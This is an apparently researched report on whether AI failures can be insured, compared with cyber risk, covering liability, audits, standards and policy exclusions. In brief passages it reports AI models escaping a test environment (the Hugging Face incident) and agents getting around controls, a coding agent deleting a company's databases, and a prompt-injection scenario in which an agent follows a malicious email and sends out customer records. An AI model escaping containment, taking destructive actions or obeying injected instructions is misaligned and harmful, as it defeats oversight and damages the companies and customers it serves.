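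Certifying an AI failure would be harder than certifying an attack, particularly if the claims came from several models over several years. A government backstop for insurers would also not help uninsured companies, and insured companies would still pay their deductibles and any losses above their limits. If the government charged too little for the backstop, companies and insurers would have less reason to avoid depending on the same few models. Leung and colleagues expect a backstop to come last, if at all, because no AI catastrophe has yet forced governments to consider one.

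## Hidden information, incentives and legal responsibility

So far, every firm in the imaginary pool has had the same 1% chance of a loss. In practice, some companies use AI much more carefully than others, and companies usually know more about their own habits than an insurer does. Adverse selection happens when riskier customers are keener to buy insurance than safer ones. Moral hazard happens when customers take less care because they have insurance.

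### How hidden information shrinks a market

Suppose staff at half the firms approve every payment an AI agent makes, which keeps the chance of a $1 million loss at 0.5% a year. The other half let the agent pay unsupervised, and their chance is 3%. The expected annual losses are $5,000 and $30,000 per firm. An insurer that can't tell the firms apart must charge each at least the average, $17,500, to break even.

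Under Bernoulli's rule, a safe firm worth $1.2 million would pay at most about $10,700 for cover, so it doesn't buy. Only the risky firms remain, and the break-even premium rises to $30,000. They still buy, because under the same rule they would pay up to about $62,800. The insurer stays in business, but the safe half of the firms have no cover, even though they and an insurer that knew they were safe would both have accepted a price of $8,000.

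The economists Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz showed in the 1970s that insurers can get customers to sort themselves by risk. In this example, an insurer could sell full cover for $30,000 and a small policy, paying up to $340,000, for $1,700. The risky firms would choose full cover because the small policy would leave them too exposed. The safe firms would choose the small policy, but would then bear $660,000 of any loss. Low limits on AI policies may therefore reflect hidden information as well as fear of large claims.

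A government could also stop the safe firms from leaving by making insurance compulsory. The safe firms would then each pay $17,500, which is $12,500 more than their expected loss, and the risky firms would have no new reason to be careful. For the most advanced AI systems, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* favors a narrow, demanding mandate over a broad, permissive one.

Moral hazard can turn a safe firm into a risky one. Suppose checking the agent's payments costs a firm $15,000 a year and reduces its expected loss by $25,000. Without insurance, the checks are worth the money. With full insurance at a fixed premium, the firm saves $15,000 by dropping them, and the insurer's expected claims rise by $25,000. Making the firm bear 20% of each loss isn't enough, because the checks would then save it only $5,000. If the firm looks only at expected costs, it has to bear at least 60% of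 each loss before the checks pay for themselves.

Xu and colleagues point out that insured companies may also give their AI agents higher-stakes work. An agent's supplier may spend less on safety if its customers' insurance pays for failures and nobody holds the supplier responsible.

Cyber insurance has an additional incentive problem, because insurers that reimburse ransoms may encourage criminals to demand them. This problem doesn't arise with AI failures, which involve no attacker.

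### What insurers can't see

A cyber underwriter can scan a company's internet-facing systems and find an outdated login page, but the scan won't show that the company has given an AI agent access to its bank account. The table lists what an insurer would want to know about a customer's AI and the nearest equivalent in cyber underwriting.

| What the insurer needs to know | Why it matters | Nearest cyber equivalent |
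|---|---|---|
| Which models the company runs, including those inside software it bought | Models fail at different rates, and customers that share one may fail together | Which software it runs; scans find some of it |
| What tasks the AI does | Bad medical advice costs more than a bad product description | Which systems and data the business depends on; questionnaires ask |
| What permissions the AI has | An agent that can only draft payments can't send one | Who can log in to which systems; insurers mostly rely on the customer's answers |
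| What has changed since the policy began | A new model or task can change the risk | New flaws and settings; repeated scans find some of them |

An AI agent's permissions, for example, affect its risk but aren't visible from outside the company. Trout and colleagues cite a "rule of two", under which an agent should have at most two of three abilities: reading material from strangers, seeing private data, and sending messages or making important changes. An agent with all three could read a malicious email, follow its instructions and send customer records to the thief. An insurer would have to examine the agent's settings to know whether a company follows the rule.

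Insurers currently collect little of this information. CSIS reports that the Lloyd's Market Association, which surveyed 144 participants, explained that "insurers are remote to insureds' use of AI" and that most answers rested on opinion instead of data. Nearly half of the underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but in a separate Deloitte survey only one company in five described its governance of autonomous agents as mature. Trout and colleagues see this gap as a sign that underwriters are misjudging the risk, though they acknowledge that underwriters may have turned away the worst applicants. The comparison is also inexact because "adequate" is a lower standard than "mature".

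Sometimes the customer doesn't know its own risk either, for instance when employees use AI tools without approval. If a company doesn't know that it is riskier than average, it has no special reason to buy insurance, so adverse selection doesn't arise. The insurer still has trouble setting a price, and asking the customer more questions won't help.

Changes during the policy period are harder to deal with. A company might try a chatbot on 100 customers in January and offer it to all its customers by June, while the premium stays the same. Trout and colleagues report that AI use tends to jump when a company moves from a trial to everyday operation. Cyber risks also change within a year, but insurers can repeat their scans without the customer's help.

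Underwriters have begun to ask for records of bias tests and of how people supervise the AI. According to Zorz's interview with the insurance lawyer David Halbreich, statements in an application can become warranties, which are promises on which the cover depends. If a company states that a person reviews every loan decision and its staff skip the reviews on a busy day, the insurer may refuse a claim. This threat gives applicants a reason to answer honestly, but it also makes the policy less dependable for a company that made an honest mistake.

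### Who is to blame for a loss

Suppose an online pharmacy's chatbot recommends twice the safe dose of a medicine, and a customer falls ill. One company developed the language model, and another used it to build the chatbot. The pharmacy put the chatbot on its website, and an employee who saw the answer told the customer to follow it. Any of the four might have prevented the harm.

Trout and colleagues suggest that an investigator put the same question to the language model alone, without the chatbot company's additions, and check the data, instructions and reference documents that the company supplied. One correct answer wouldn't rule out a fault in the model, though. If the model gets the dose wrong once in 1,000 tries, the investigator needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the error. The developer may also have retired that version by then. Trout and colleagues expect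 few claims to be large enough to justify such work.

Contracts often determine who pays before anyone establishes the cause. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, according to CSIS, and other leading developers offer similar terms. If the chatbot company paid OpenAI $50,000 in that time and owes the patient $2 million, it can recover at most $50,000 from OpenAI under those terms, even if the model alone was at fault. The chatbot company's insurer faces the same cap, because an insurer that pays a claim generally takes over only the rights its customer had. As an exception, developers agree to protect customers against intellectual property claims.

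These caps don't bind the patient, who never signed the contract and can still try to sue the developer. Courts have decided few such cases, and the best-known ones involve different parts of the chain:

- In the Air Canada case, a tribunal held the company that used the chatbot responsible for what it told a customer.
- In *Mobley v. Workday*, the defendant sells hiring software that other companies use. A federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that the case could proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. This ruling let the applicant pursue the seller directly but didn't find that the software discriminated.
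- In the Florida crash case, Tesla's 33% share of the blame cost it about $43 million in compensation, but the jury added $200 million to punish the company, so that share was a poor guide to its bill.

None of these cases divided a loss among the developer of a general-purpose model, a company that built a product on it and a company that used the product. An insurer covering any one of the three therefore has little basis for estimating what share it would pay.

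### What the law settles

The European Union has gone further by statute. Under a 2024 directive that member states must apply from December 9, 2026, software and AI systems count as products. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people without proof that it was careless. The claimant still has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, though a court can presume this when technical complexity makes proof too difficult. The maker can also be liable for faulty updates and missing security updates for as long as it controls the software, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

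The directive covers people, not companies, and excludes purely financial losses, so the pharmacy's customer could use these rules but a shop that lost money on an invented discount could not. Consumers can claim for lost data, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026), but a company whose agent deletes its database can't. JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes, and ActuIA's account suggests that the directive won't change this.

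Countries may apply the new rules unevenly at first. Five days before the deadline, Januschewsky found that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. CSIS also cites law professor Andrea Bertolini, who thinks the update keeps the features that made the 1985 version ineffective and left it with few successful claims.

A separate AI Liability Directive would have helped victims sue over other kinds of AI harm, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the case for a new attempt. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers disagree about reviving such rules. UK law mostly treats AI as a service or digital content, so an injured person usually has to prove negligence.

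Many legal scholars argue that sellers should pay for harm caused by AI regardless of fault, because AI decisions are too opaque for victims to prove carelessness or a defect. Mark Geistfeld disputes this reasoning in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (abstract on LexBlog), arguing that the standard theory is biased toward liability without fault.

Such a rule would spare insurers many arguments about who was careless, and more claims would succeed. If it placed all liability on developers, it would be easier to tell who pays, but the losses would be harder to pool because a handful of companies would carry most of the risk.

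Cyber insurers can avoid much of this difficulty when a policy covers the customer's own losses. If ransomware stops a factory, the insurer doesn't need to know whether the software maker or an employee was more to blame. An AI policy could cover a deleted database in the same way. Legal uncertainty is a greater obstacle for policies that cover harm to others.

### Audits and standards

An insurer could use an audit to find out which firms are safe. In the earlier example, a safe firm would pay up to $10,700 for cover against an expected loss of $5,000. If the insurer also needs $3,000 for running costs, the audit can cost at most $2,700 a year, and less once the insurer pays its investors. That may be enough for an automated test but not for several days of an expert's time. Trout and colleagues accept that thorough checks currently take too much work for many customers.

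A shared standard could lower the cost, because one audit would serve several insurers. Trout and colleagues compare four standards, which differ greatly in how much they require. The last column shows how each deals with hallucinations.

| Standard | Issuer | Certificate | Revised | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | International Organization for Standardization | Yes | Every few years | No mention; companies design their own checks |
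| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST, a US government agency | No | Every few years | Recommends safeguards |
| STAR for AI | Cloud Security Alliance | Yes | Unknown | Includes them in a general check of outputs |
| AIUC-1 | Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | Yes | Quarterly | Requires safeguards and a pass in outside tests |

AIUC-1 gives an underwriter the most specific evidence. However, the company that issues it employs the lead author of the comparison and requires certification for the insurance it sells. The company loses money if certified customers have many claims, so it has a reason to keep the standard strict, but it also earns money from every certificate and policy it sells. Nobody yet has enough claims data to show that certified companies lose less.

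Cyber insurance has a longer record, but experts disagree about what it shows. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that cyber insurers improved security by requiring safeguards and offering discounts for them, and recommends the same for AI. According to CSIS, research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage, set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently.

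Trout and colleagues give two pieces of evidence for the more hopeful view. The best quarter of large US cyber insurers had an average loss ratio of 29%, more than 20 percentage points below the market. But they ranked the insurers by loss ratio, so luck alone would produce a gap even if all the insurers were equally skilled. They also cite a German survey in which insured companies' cyber losses grew by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. Insurance may have slowed the growth in losses, or more careful companies may have been more likely to buy it.

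### Whether an audit survives a model update

An audit describes a system as it was when the auditor tested it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that fixed reports can become stale within days or weeks. It recommends that each certificate name the model version and the changes that would require a new evaluation.

When a company uses a provider's model, its audit evidence expires whenever the provider changes that model, according to *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of fairness audits. The study advises these companies to stay on one version of the model where the provider allows it, record which version answered each request and treat any notice of a change as a reason to audit again.

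*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) explains that auditors can often reuse test questions, scoring rules and evidence about unchanged parts of the system in repeat audits. If the model has changed materially, they need new evidence about its answers.

*RADE* (2026) offers a simple way to measure how much an update has changed a system's behavior:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)].

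Here *x* is a request, and *g* is the type of outcome each version produces, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorizing an action. If the old and new versions produce different types of outcome for 150 of 10,000 test requests, *D* is 1.5%, and an auditor can begin with those 150. But *D* doesn't count changes within a type. If the old version quoted $500 for a bicycle and the new one quotes $50, both outcomes count as answers, so the error doesn't affect *D*.

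Controls outside the model may stay reliable for longer. If a bank blocks any payment above $10,000 that a person hasn't approved, the limit applies whichever model runs the agent. But more capable models may still get around controls that stopped older ones. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment through a previously unknown flaw in the software containing them, according to CSIS.

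Regular tests limit how old the evidence can get. If a provider changes its model at a random time between quarterly tests, an insurer relies on outdated results for about six weeks on average. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) therefore recommends new assessments at planned intervals and after important changes. Schneider and Szpruch, in *The New Frontier*, want a review after every modification, with continuous monitoring in between.

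Trout and colleagues propose that insurers monitor customers' AI use with data obtained directly from model providers, much as some car insurers use devices that record how people drive. The data could show which model version a customer uses, whether it has turned off the provider's safety filters and how often its agents make payments. An insurer could then charge more when use grows. But a provider might be reluctant to share records that could show its own model caused a loss, and customers may not want an insurer to see how they work.

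Updates also affect cyber risk, as CrowdStrike's faulty update showed. But a typical software update leaves most of a program's behavior unchanged, whereas a new AI model can answer any question differently.

### The insurance stack

Trout and colleagues combine these remedies in a July 2026 plan for what they call an insurance stack for AI agents. It has eight parts: shared incident data, catastrophe models, technical standards, clear policy wording, evaluation of customers, pricing, monitoring and claims handling.

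The stack is hard to set up because each part is less useful until the others exist. For example, an insurer might exclude losses caused by a developer's model to limit accumulation risk. To apply the exclusion, the insurer has to show that the model was at fault, which requires detailed logs. The customer will probably have those logs only if a standard or the policy required them.

According to the plan, large companies could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if insurers cooperate. One precedent it cites is a project in which American anesthesiologists and malpractice insurers pooled confidential claims to find out what was going wrong. Doctors who adopted the resulting practices paid 15% to 25% less for insurance, and deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better monitoring equipment also spread in those years, so the fall in deaths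 wasn't all due to the project. The project's lessons also stayed useful because patients' bodies don't change every few months the way AI systems do.

### The CSIS recommendations

Gregory Allen's September 2026 paper for CSIS asks American governments to do four things:

1. Build a federal database of AI incidents at NIST, with anonymous voluntary reports and compulsory ones for severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure.
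2. Bring state and federal officials together to judge how broad AI exclusions should be, map the gaps in cover and set a deadline for insurers to state whether each type of policy covers AI.
3. Prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses, to sit above money from insurers and the AI industry.
4. License independent organizations to verify AI systems, and speed up work on the standards they would use.

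Allen would start with the database because the other measures need its data. It would be modeled on a US aviation program that accepts anonymous reports of near misses and gives people who report them some protection from penalties. AI incidents may be easier to share than cyber incidents, since a report that a chatbot invented a medical code doesn't help an attacker the way a report of an unpatched flaw does. Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that insurers make good regulators, also want standardized incident data.

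As with today's incident lists, insurers couldn't calculate a loss rate from the database without a count of AI users. Even a perfect database wouldn't remove adverse selection. In the example, the insurer would learn that the average firm has a 1.75% chance of a loss, but not which firms have a 0.5% chance.

The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate market to develop, as one did for cyber risks. Allen replies that better information would still help that market develop sooner.

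Of the recommendations, verification addresses hidden information most directly. A 2026 Connecticut law lets the state license up to five verification organizations in a pilot starting in July 2027. Participation is voluntary, and a successful verification counts as evidence in a company's favor in civil lawsuits. An Ohio bill, still in committee in August, would go further and presume that a verified company isn't liable for the kinds of harm the verification covered, unless the claimant has strong evidence of misconduct or concealment.

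The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks did with the agencies that gave high ratings to bad mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen answers that the state would license verifiers, and that both states' plans bar verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. These rules don't stop a developer from choosing the most lenient licensed verifier. Allen's paper received funding from Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the verification model.

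Even a moderately lenient verifier could cause safe firms to stop buying insurance. Suppose all the safe firms in the example pass and the insurer's running costs are $3,000 per firm. If one risky firm in ten also passes, the verified firms have an average expected loss of about $7,300. The premium is then at least $10,300, which leaves a safe firm only about $400 to spend on verification. If one risky firm in five passes, the premium rises to about $12,200, and the safe firms stop buying insurance, as they did when nobody checked.

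## Cyber risk and AI failure judged by the same criteria

Information asymmetry is only one of Berliner's nine criteria. AI failure could score badly on it and still be no harder to insure than cyber risk overall, so a fair comparison has to assess both risks on all nine. Martin Eling, who directs the Institute of Insurance Economics at the University of St. Gallen, worked on one such assessment for each risk.

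### Cyber risk in 2015

Biener, Eling and Wirfs (2015) made the first systematic assessment of cyber risk, *Insurability of Cyber Risk*. They searched a database of 22,075 business losses reported between 1971 and 2009 and found 994 that involved computer systems or data. They also reviewed earlier research and interviewed four insurers and 16 actual or potential buyers from financial firms.

The average cyber loss was $40.5 million, compared with $99.7 million for the non-cyber losses in the database. Half the cyber losses were below $1.9 million. A third of the cyber total came from one case in 2005, when $13.3 billion was laundered through a Bank of China branch after employees manipulated its controls.

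Because cyber losses were smaller than the other losses and insurers could cap what they paid, Biener and colleagues saw no problem with the maximum or average loss. A policy limit of $50 million, the highest standard limit they found among insurers in Switzerland, would have covered 92% of the cases in full. They also concluded that cyber losses happened often enough to insure.

They judged three criteria problematic:

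- **Randomness of loss.** Companies use similar systems with the same weaknesses, insurers had little data, and the risk kept changing.
- **Information asymmetry.** Insured companies might neglect their security, and companies that had already suffered an attack seemed keener to buy.
- **Cover limits.** Policies had so many exclusions that neither buyers nor sellers were sure what they covered.

The worry about randomness came more from earlier research than from the new data, in which only 16.8% of cyber losses were linked to a loss at another company, compared with 25% of non-cyber losses.

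Biener and colleagues concluded that these problems were holding back a sustainable market. US insurers were then collecting about $1.3 billion a year in cyber premiums. Worldwide premiums have since reached $15.3 billion. A market can therefore grow even when the risk does badly on three criteria, though cyber insurance still covers only a small share of losses.

### What later work changed

The 2015 data end before the NotPetya attack and the ransomware surge. The Geneva Association (2023), working with Eling's institute, applied the nine criteria again and split cyber risk into two categories.

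Common cyber risks, such as data breaches and ransomware, were rated unproblematic on five criteria, potentially problematic on three and highly problematic only on randomness. Attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids, were rated highly problematic on randomness, maximum loss and cover limits. In one Lloyd's scenario, an attack on a major payments system costs the world economy $3.5 trillion, about 230 times annual cyber premiums. Insurers would owe only part of that, but the 2015 conclusion that the maximum loss is manageable now holds only for everyday incidents.

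*Cyber Risk Accumulation* (Pain, 2023) found that insurers were getting better at estimating cyber catastrophes but that their models were still immature. Insurers used the models to inform their decisions but relied on them only partly when deciding how much capital to hold.

### Generative AI in 2025

Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, rated generative AI with traffic-light colors. Green means minimal challenges, yellow means some challenges, and red means a violation of insurability under traditional insurance models. They gave three reds:

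- **Maximum possible loss.** Faulty code written by AI could disrupt services on a huge scale, and a flaw in a medical system could harm many patients. Losses could be especially large if a failure went on for a long time.
- **Average loss.** Misinformation or a regulator's fine could make a typical incident expensive.
- **Information asymmetry.** Insurers struggle to check how companies manage their AI, and companies can change a system after they buy cover.

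Jia and colleagues have milder concerns about the other six criteria. Unless someone systematically checks an AI system's outputs, it is hard to tell whether its failures happen at random. Insurers have little data on how often losses occur, but Jia and colleagues expect enough losses to learn from in the medium term. Uncertainty may make premiums too high for small businesses and coverage limits too low for heavy users of AI. Society may object to insurance for harmful or biased content, and the law on copyright and liability is still changing.

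### How CSIS reports the verdicts

The CSIS summary lists three of the nine criteria as failed and five as under strain, which matches the Geneva Association's assessment, where one is green. The key judgments in the same CSIS paper contradict this summary. They list loss frequency as a failure instead of average loss, and put the other six criteria at risk, which leaves none green. A later section lists the three failed criteria correctly.

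Neither text names the green criterion. CSIS's reasons for the yellow ratings cover premiums, limits, public policy and the law, so the green must be either randomness or loss frequency. Jia and colleagues call the randomness criterion "challenging" and expect loss frequency to become sufficient, so the green is probably loss frequency. If so, generative AI did best on a criterion that the CSIS key judgments list as a failure.

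CSIS also makes the assessment sound firmer and broader than it is. It says the verdicts draw on a survey of 600 insurance buyers, but the survey asked about AI use and demand for cover, which bear on only a few of the criteria. Jia and colleagues call their ratings "inherently subjective" and offer them as a basis for discussion. CSIS concludes that "AI does not yet pass", but the ratings are for generative AI, and Jia and colleagues consider traditional AI relatively insurable.

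### The verdicts side by side

The table's last column compares generative AI with the 2023 verdicts on common cyber risks. This comparison isn't part of any of the three assessments.

| Criterion | Cyber risk, 2015 | Common cyber risks, 2023 | Generative AI, 2025 | Which is worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness of loss | Problematic | Highly problematic | Probably some challenges | Cyber |
| Maximum possible loss | Not problematic | Unproblematic | Violation | AI |
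| Average loss per event | Not problematic | Unproblematic | Violation | AI |
| Loss exposure | Not problematic | Unproblematic | Probably minimal challenges | Neither |
| Information asymmetry | Problematic | Potentially problematic | Violation | AI |
| Insurance premium | Increasingly less problematic | Potentially problematic | Some challenges | Neither |
| Cover limits | Problematic | Potentially problematic | Some challenges | Neither |
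| Public policy | Less problematic | Unproblematic | Some challenges | AI, slightly |
| Legal restrictions | Less problematic | Unproblematic | Some challenges | AI, slightly |

Generative AI is worse than common cyber risks on five criteria and better on one, which supports the claim that AI is harder to insure. Compared with attacks on critical infrastructure, however, AI is worse on four criteria and better on three.

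Some of the differences in the table may arise because the assessors placed the same problem under different criteria. Biener and colleagues discuss many companies suffering losses together under randomness. Jia and colleagues mention systemic risk under maximum loss, and CSIS attributes the red rating there to a defect in one model that hits thousands of companies. Cyber risk's worst mark and one of AI's three reds may therefore both reflect accumulation, and the table can't show which risk has more of it.

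The red rating for average loss has the weakest support. Jia and colleagues give no average, and most of their examples, such as misinformation campaigns and fines for copyright violations, aren't AI failures. Two of the four examples CSIS adds, the Arup fraud and Anthropic's copyright settlement, aren't AI failures either. The other two are Air Canada's small refund and a $110 million defamation claim, which Google may never have to pay, over the AI summaries in its search results. CSIS argues that losses ranging from hundreds of dollars to $1.5 billion make any premium a guess. But Biener and colleagues found the average cyber loss unproblematic even though losses in the 2015 data ranged from $100,000 to $13.3 billion.

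The red rating for information asymmetry is better supported, because it matches underwriters' reports of how little information they can get. Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine, who contributed to the Geneva Association's report, argues that insurers can often judge cyber risk from public data and security scores, while a company's AI is mostly hidden inside the company. Cyber's advantage may be smaller than this suggests, since Ning's study of US broker data found that outside security scores had little effect on premiums.

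### Limits of the comparison

Insurers had been selling cyber cover for almost 20 years when cyber risk was assessed in 2015, while AI insurance was only starting when generative AI was assessed in 2025. Some of AI's poor marks, such as those for missing data and uncertain prices, may come from its being new. Jia and colleagues find challenges to insurability "at least in the short term", which leaves open the possibility that AI will eventually become as insurable as cyber risk. Their report also describes generative AI as of early 2025, before incidents such as a coding agent deleting PocketOS's databases.

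All the verdicts are expert judgments, and the experts used different scales and standards. "Violation" and "highly problematic" are each the lowest grade on their scale, although "violation" sounds worse. Biener and colleagues asked whether cyber losses were large compared with other business losses, and gave insurers credit for capping their payments. Jia and colleagues asked whether AI could cause catastrophic losses, and treated low limits as a separate weakness. If Jia and colleagues had given the same credit for limits, the red rating for maximum loss might have been yellow, because a $50 million limit protects an insurer equally well from a single AI claim and a single cyber claim.

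The generative AI ratings also cover attacks and lawsuits over training data, which aren't AI failures. These account for some of the largest losses in the assessment, so AI failure alone might get better ratings. But the ratings leave out failures of traditional AI, such as a bank's loan-screening model.

### Where AI failure may be easier to insure

For an insurer, the clearest advantage of AI failure over cyber risk is the lack of an adversary, which affects precautions as well as the value of past claims. Pain explains that the harm from a cyberattack depends partly on the attackers' motives and resources. A thief who meets a new defense looks for another way in, but if a shop blocks its chatbot from offering discounts above 20%, the chatbot's other errors don't become more common. An insurer can therefore expect a precaution against AI errors to work for longer, at least until the model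 changes.

This advantage is smaller for AI agents, which can get around an obstacle without anyone intending harm, as happened in the 2026 test incidents.

Moral hazard, which is part of the information asymmetry criterion, may also be less of a problem for AI failure than for cyber risk. Biener and colleagues point out that a company's cyber security depends partly on the security of the companies it is connected to, so each has less reason to invest in its own. A retailer with strong passwords can still lose customer records through a careless supplier. By contrast, a bank whose staff review its loan model's decisions gets most of the benefit of those reviews, whatever other banks do. But insurance can still make the bank less careful, and the insurer has more trouble noticing this than it does with careless cyber security.

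AI failure also does better on public policy, because covering it doesn't reward criminals. Biener and colleagues also worry that companies might invent cyberattacks, which are hard to trace, though a dishonest company could likewise blame its own decision on its AI. Jia and colleagues suggest that insurers exclude deliberate misuse, such as deepfakes, and cover accidental harm. AI failures are mostly accidental, so they might rate better on this criterion than generative AI as a whole. Covering discrimination would probably remain controversial.

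With AI failures, insurers would also avoid disputes over whether a state was behind an attack, but working out which company in the supply chain was at fault may be just as hard.

### Whether AI failure is too broad for one verdict

AI failures range from a wrong invoice total to a fatal crash, so it may make no sense to ask whether they are insurable as a class. Some insurers already cover specific kinds of failure. According to Carrier Management, Munich Re has sold cover for the performance of AI models since the end of 2018.

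A narrow AI failure can be easy to insure. Suppose a company sells a model that reads invoices and guarantees that it will misread no more than 2% of them. An insurer tests the model on 10,000 invoices, and it misreads 150, or 1.5%. If the customer's invoices are like those in the test, the chance that the model will misread more than 2% of the next 10,000 is less than 1%. The policy pays a fixed $100,000 if that happens, so the expected claim is less than $1,000.

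This policy avoids most of the problems that gave generative AI its red ratings. The payment is fixed, so the maximum and average loss are known. The insurer has tested the model, so it doesn't have to rely on what the customer says about it. The contract can end when the seller changes the model. The main remaining danger is that the invoices change, for instance because a supplier adopts a new format. If many customers receive the new format, they could all claim at once.

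The guarantee is easy to insure largely because it covers little. If one misread invoice leads the customer to pay $5 million to the wrong company, the policy pays nothing as long as the error rate stays below 2%. Companies mostly want insurance against losses like that.

The objection is right that a single verdict on AI failure hides large differences, such as the one Leung and colleagues found between hallucination and dependence on a few foundation models. Cyber risk is also a broad class, as the 2023 verdicts on ransomware and attacks on power grids show, so it is more useful to compare particular kinds of cover. A capped guarantee on an invoice-reading model is probably easier to insure than ransomware, because the insurer can measure the error rate and nobody is trying to raise it. Liability for whatever an AI agent does is probably harder to insure than ransomware, because the insurer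 can't see the agent's permissions, has almost no past claims to learn from and can't predict what kind of harm the agent might cause.

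## What insurers exclude, leave unstated and cover

If AI failures are hard to insure, insurers should be trying to avoid covering them, and their policies give some evidence of whether they are. A policy can exclude AI losses or expressly include them, which is called affirmative cover. A policy that does neither provides silent AI cover, which may or may not pay for a loss that nobody considered when writing the policy.

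Suppose an accounting firm's AI agent prepares a cash-flow forecast and counts a large invoice twice. The client trusts the forecast and signs a lease it can't afford. The client pays $400,000 to get out of the lease and sues the firm for that amount.

The firm has two policies that might pay. Its general liability policy covers bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Its professional liability policy, also called errors and omissions cover, pays when the firm's mistakes cost a client money. A presentation by Verisk, which supplies insurers with data and standard policy wording, treats flawed financial advice from generative AI as a professional liability risk, so the client's claim belongs under the second policy.

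### What the exclusions remove

In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from corporate policies. According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, AIG told Illinois regulators that it expected claims over generative AI to increase. AIG has also said it has no current plans to use its exclusion.

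Berkley's exclusion would rule out coverage for the accounting firm's claim. Berkley wrote it for professional liability policies and two kinds of management liability policy. It removes coverage for claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". The wording specifically includes services that incorporate AI and promises made by chatbots.

As CSIS points out, the word "alleged" means that a claimant only has to assert that AI was involved for the exclusion to apply. If an employee had typed the wrong figure but the client's lawyers blamed the AI agent, Berkley could still refuse to pay. A lawyer who knew about the exclusion would have a reason not to mention AI in the lawsuit, because the firm may not be able to pay $400,000 without its insurer. Berkley would then have to prove that the firm had used AI.

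The exclusion defines AI as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Read literally, the definition could include a spam filter. In National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, lawyers from Hunton Andrews Kurth expect disputes over it because the people who sell policies, handle claims and judge lawsuits are rarely AI engineers.

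The most widely available exclusions come from Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard forms for US insurers. It issued three optional exclusions for use from January 2026.

| Form | Policy it changes | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
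| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations, which covers harm from goods sold or work finished | Bodily injury and property damage |

Each form excludes these harms from coverage if they arise out of generative AI. The wording, reproduced in PropertyCasualty360 (2025), defines generative AI as a learning system that is trained on data and has "the ability to create content or responses".

None of the three forms affects the accounting firm's claim, because its general liability policy wouldn't have covered a purely financial loss. The forms would matter to the online pharmacy whose chatbot recommended an unsafe dose, because the customer's illness is a bodily injury. ISO confirmed in July 2026 that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

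The phrase "arising out of" doesn't specify how large a part AI must play. Matt Levin of Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, gives the example of a contractor who uses AI for only one estimate or design decision on a job. If the AI tool underestimates how much steel a deck needs, causing it to collapse, the insurer could refuse the whole claim. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects many disputes about how far the new exclusions reach.

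To explain insurers' concern, Lyons describes an AI vision system that lets a run of defective products leave a factory, causing thousands of identical claims. But a system that only sorts good products from bad ones arguably doesn't "create content or responses" in the ordinary sense. The ISO forms may therefore leave insurers exposed to the kind of loss Lyons uses to justify them.

Other exclusions use even looser wording. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes one from an actual policy that applies to claims "in any way involving" generative AI, and says customers may be able to negotiate such terms. John Doyle, who runs the broker Marsh, has warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, 2026).

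An insurer can also cover AI losses but cap the payout at a small fraction of the policy's limit. The Stack, a technology news site, describes professional liability policies with a $5 million limit but only $25,000 for AI. An accounting firm with a $400,000 AI loss would have to pay the other $375,000 itself. QBE covers fines under the EU's AI Act, but only up to 2.5% of the policy's limit.

### How many policies contain an exclusion

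Insurers have quickly prepared to use these exclusions. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Trades Coverage found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were already in force. A year earlier there had been none. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and by April state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests from large insurers' subsidiaries.

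A filing gives an insurer the option to use an exclusion, but it doesn't show that any customer's policy contains one. One insurer could also account for 40 records by filing the same form in 40 states. The title of a later article on commercial general liability (CGL) insurance, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), therefore overstates the evidence, because the article's figure is for filings, not policies. The article names Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG among the insurers that had filed by April.

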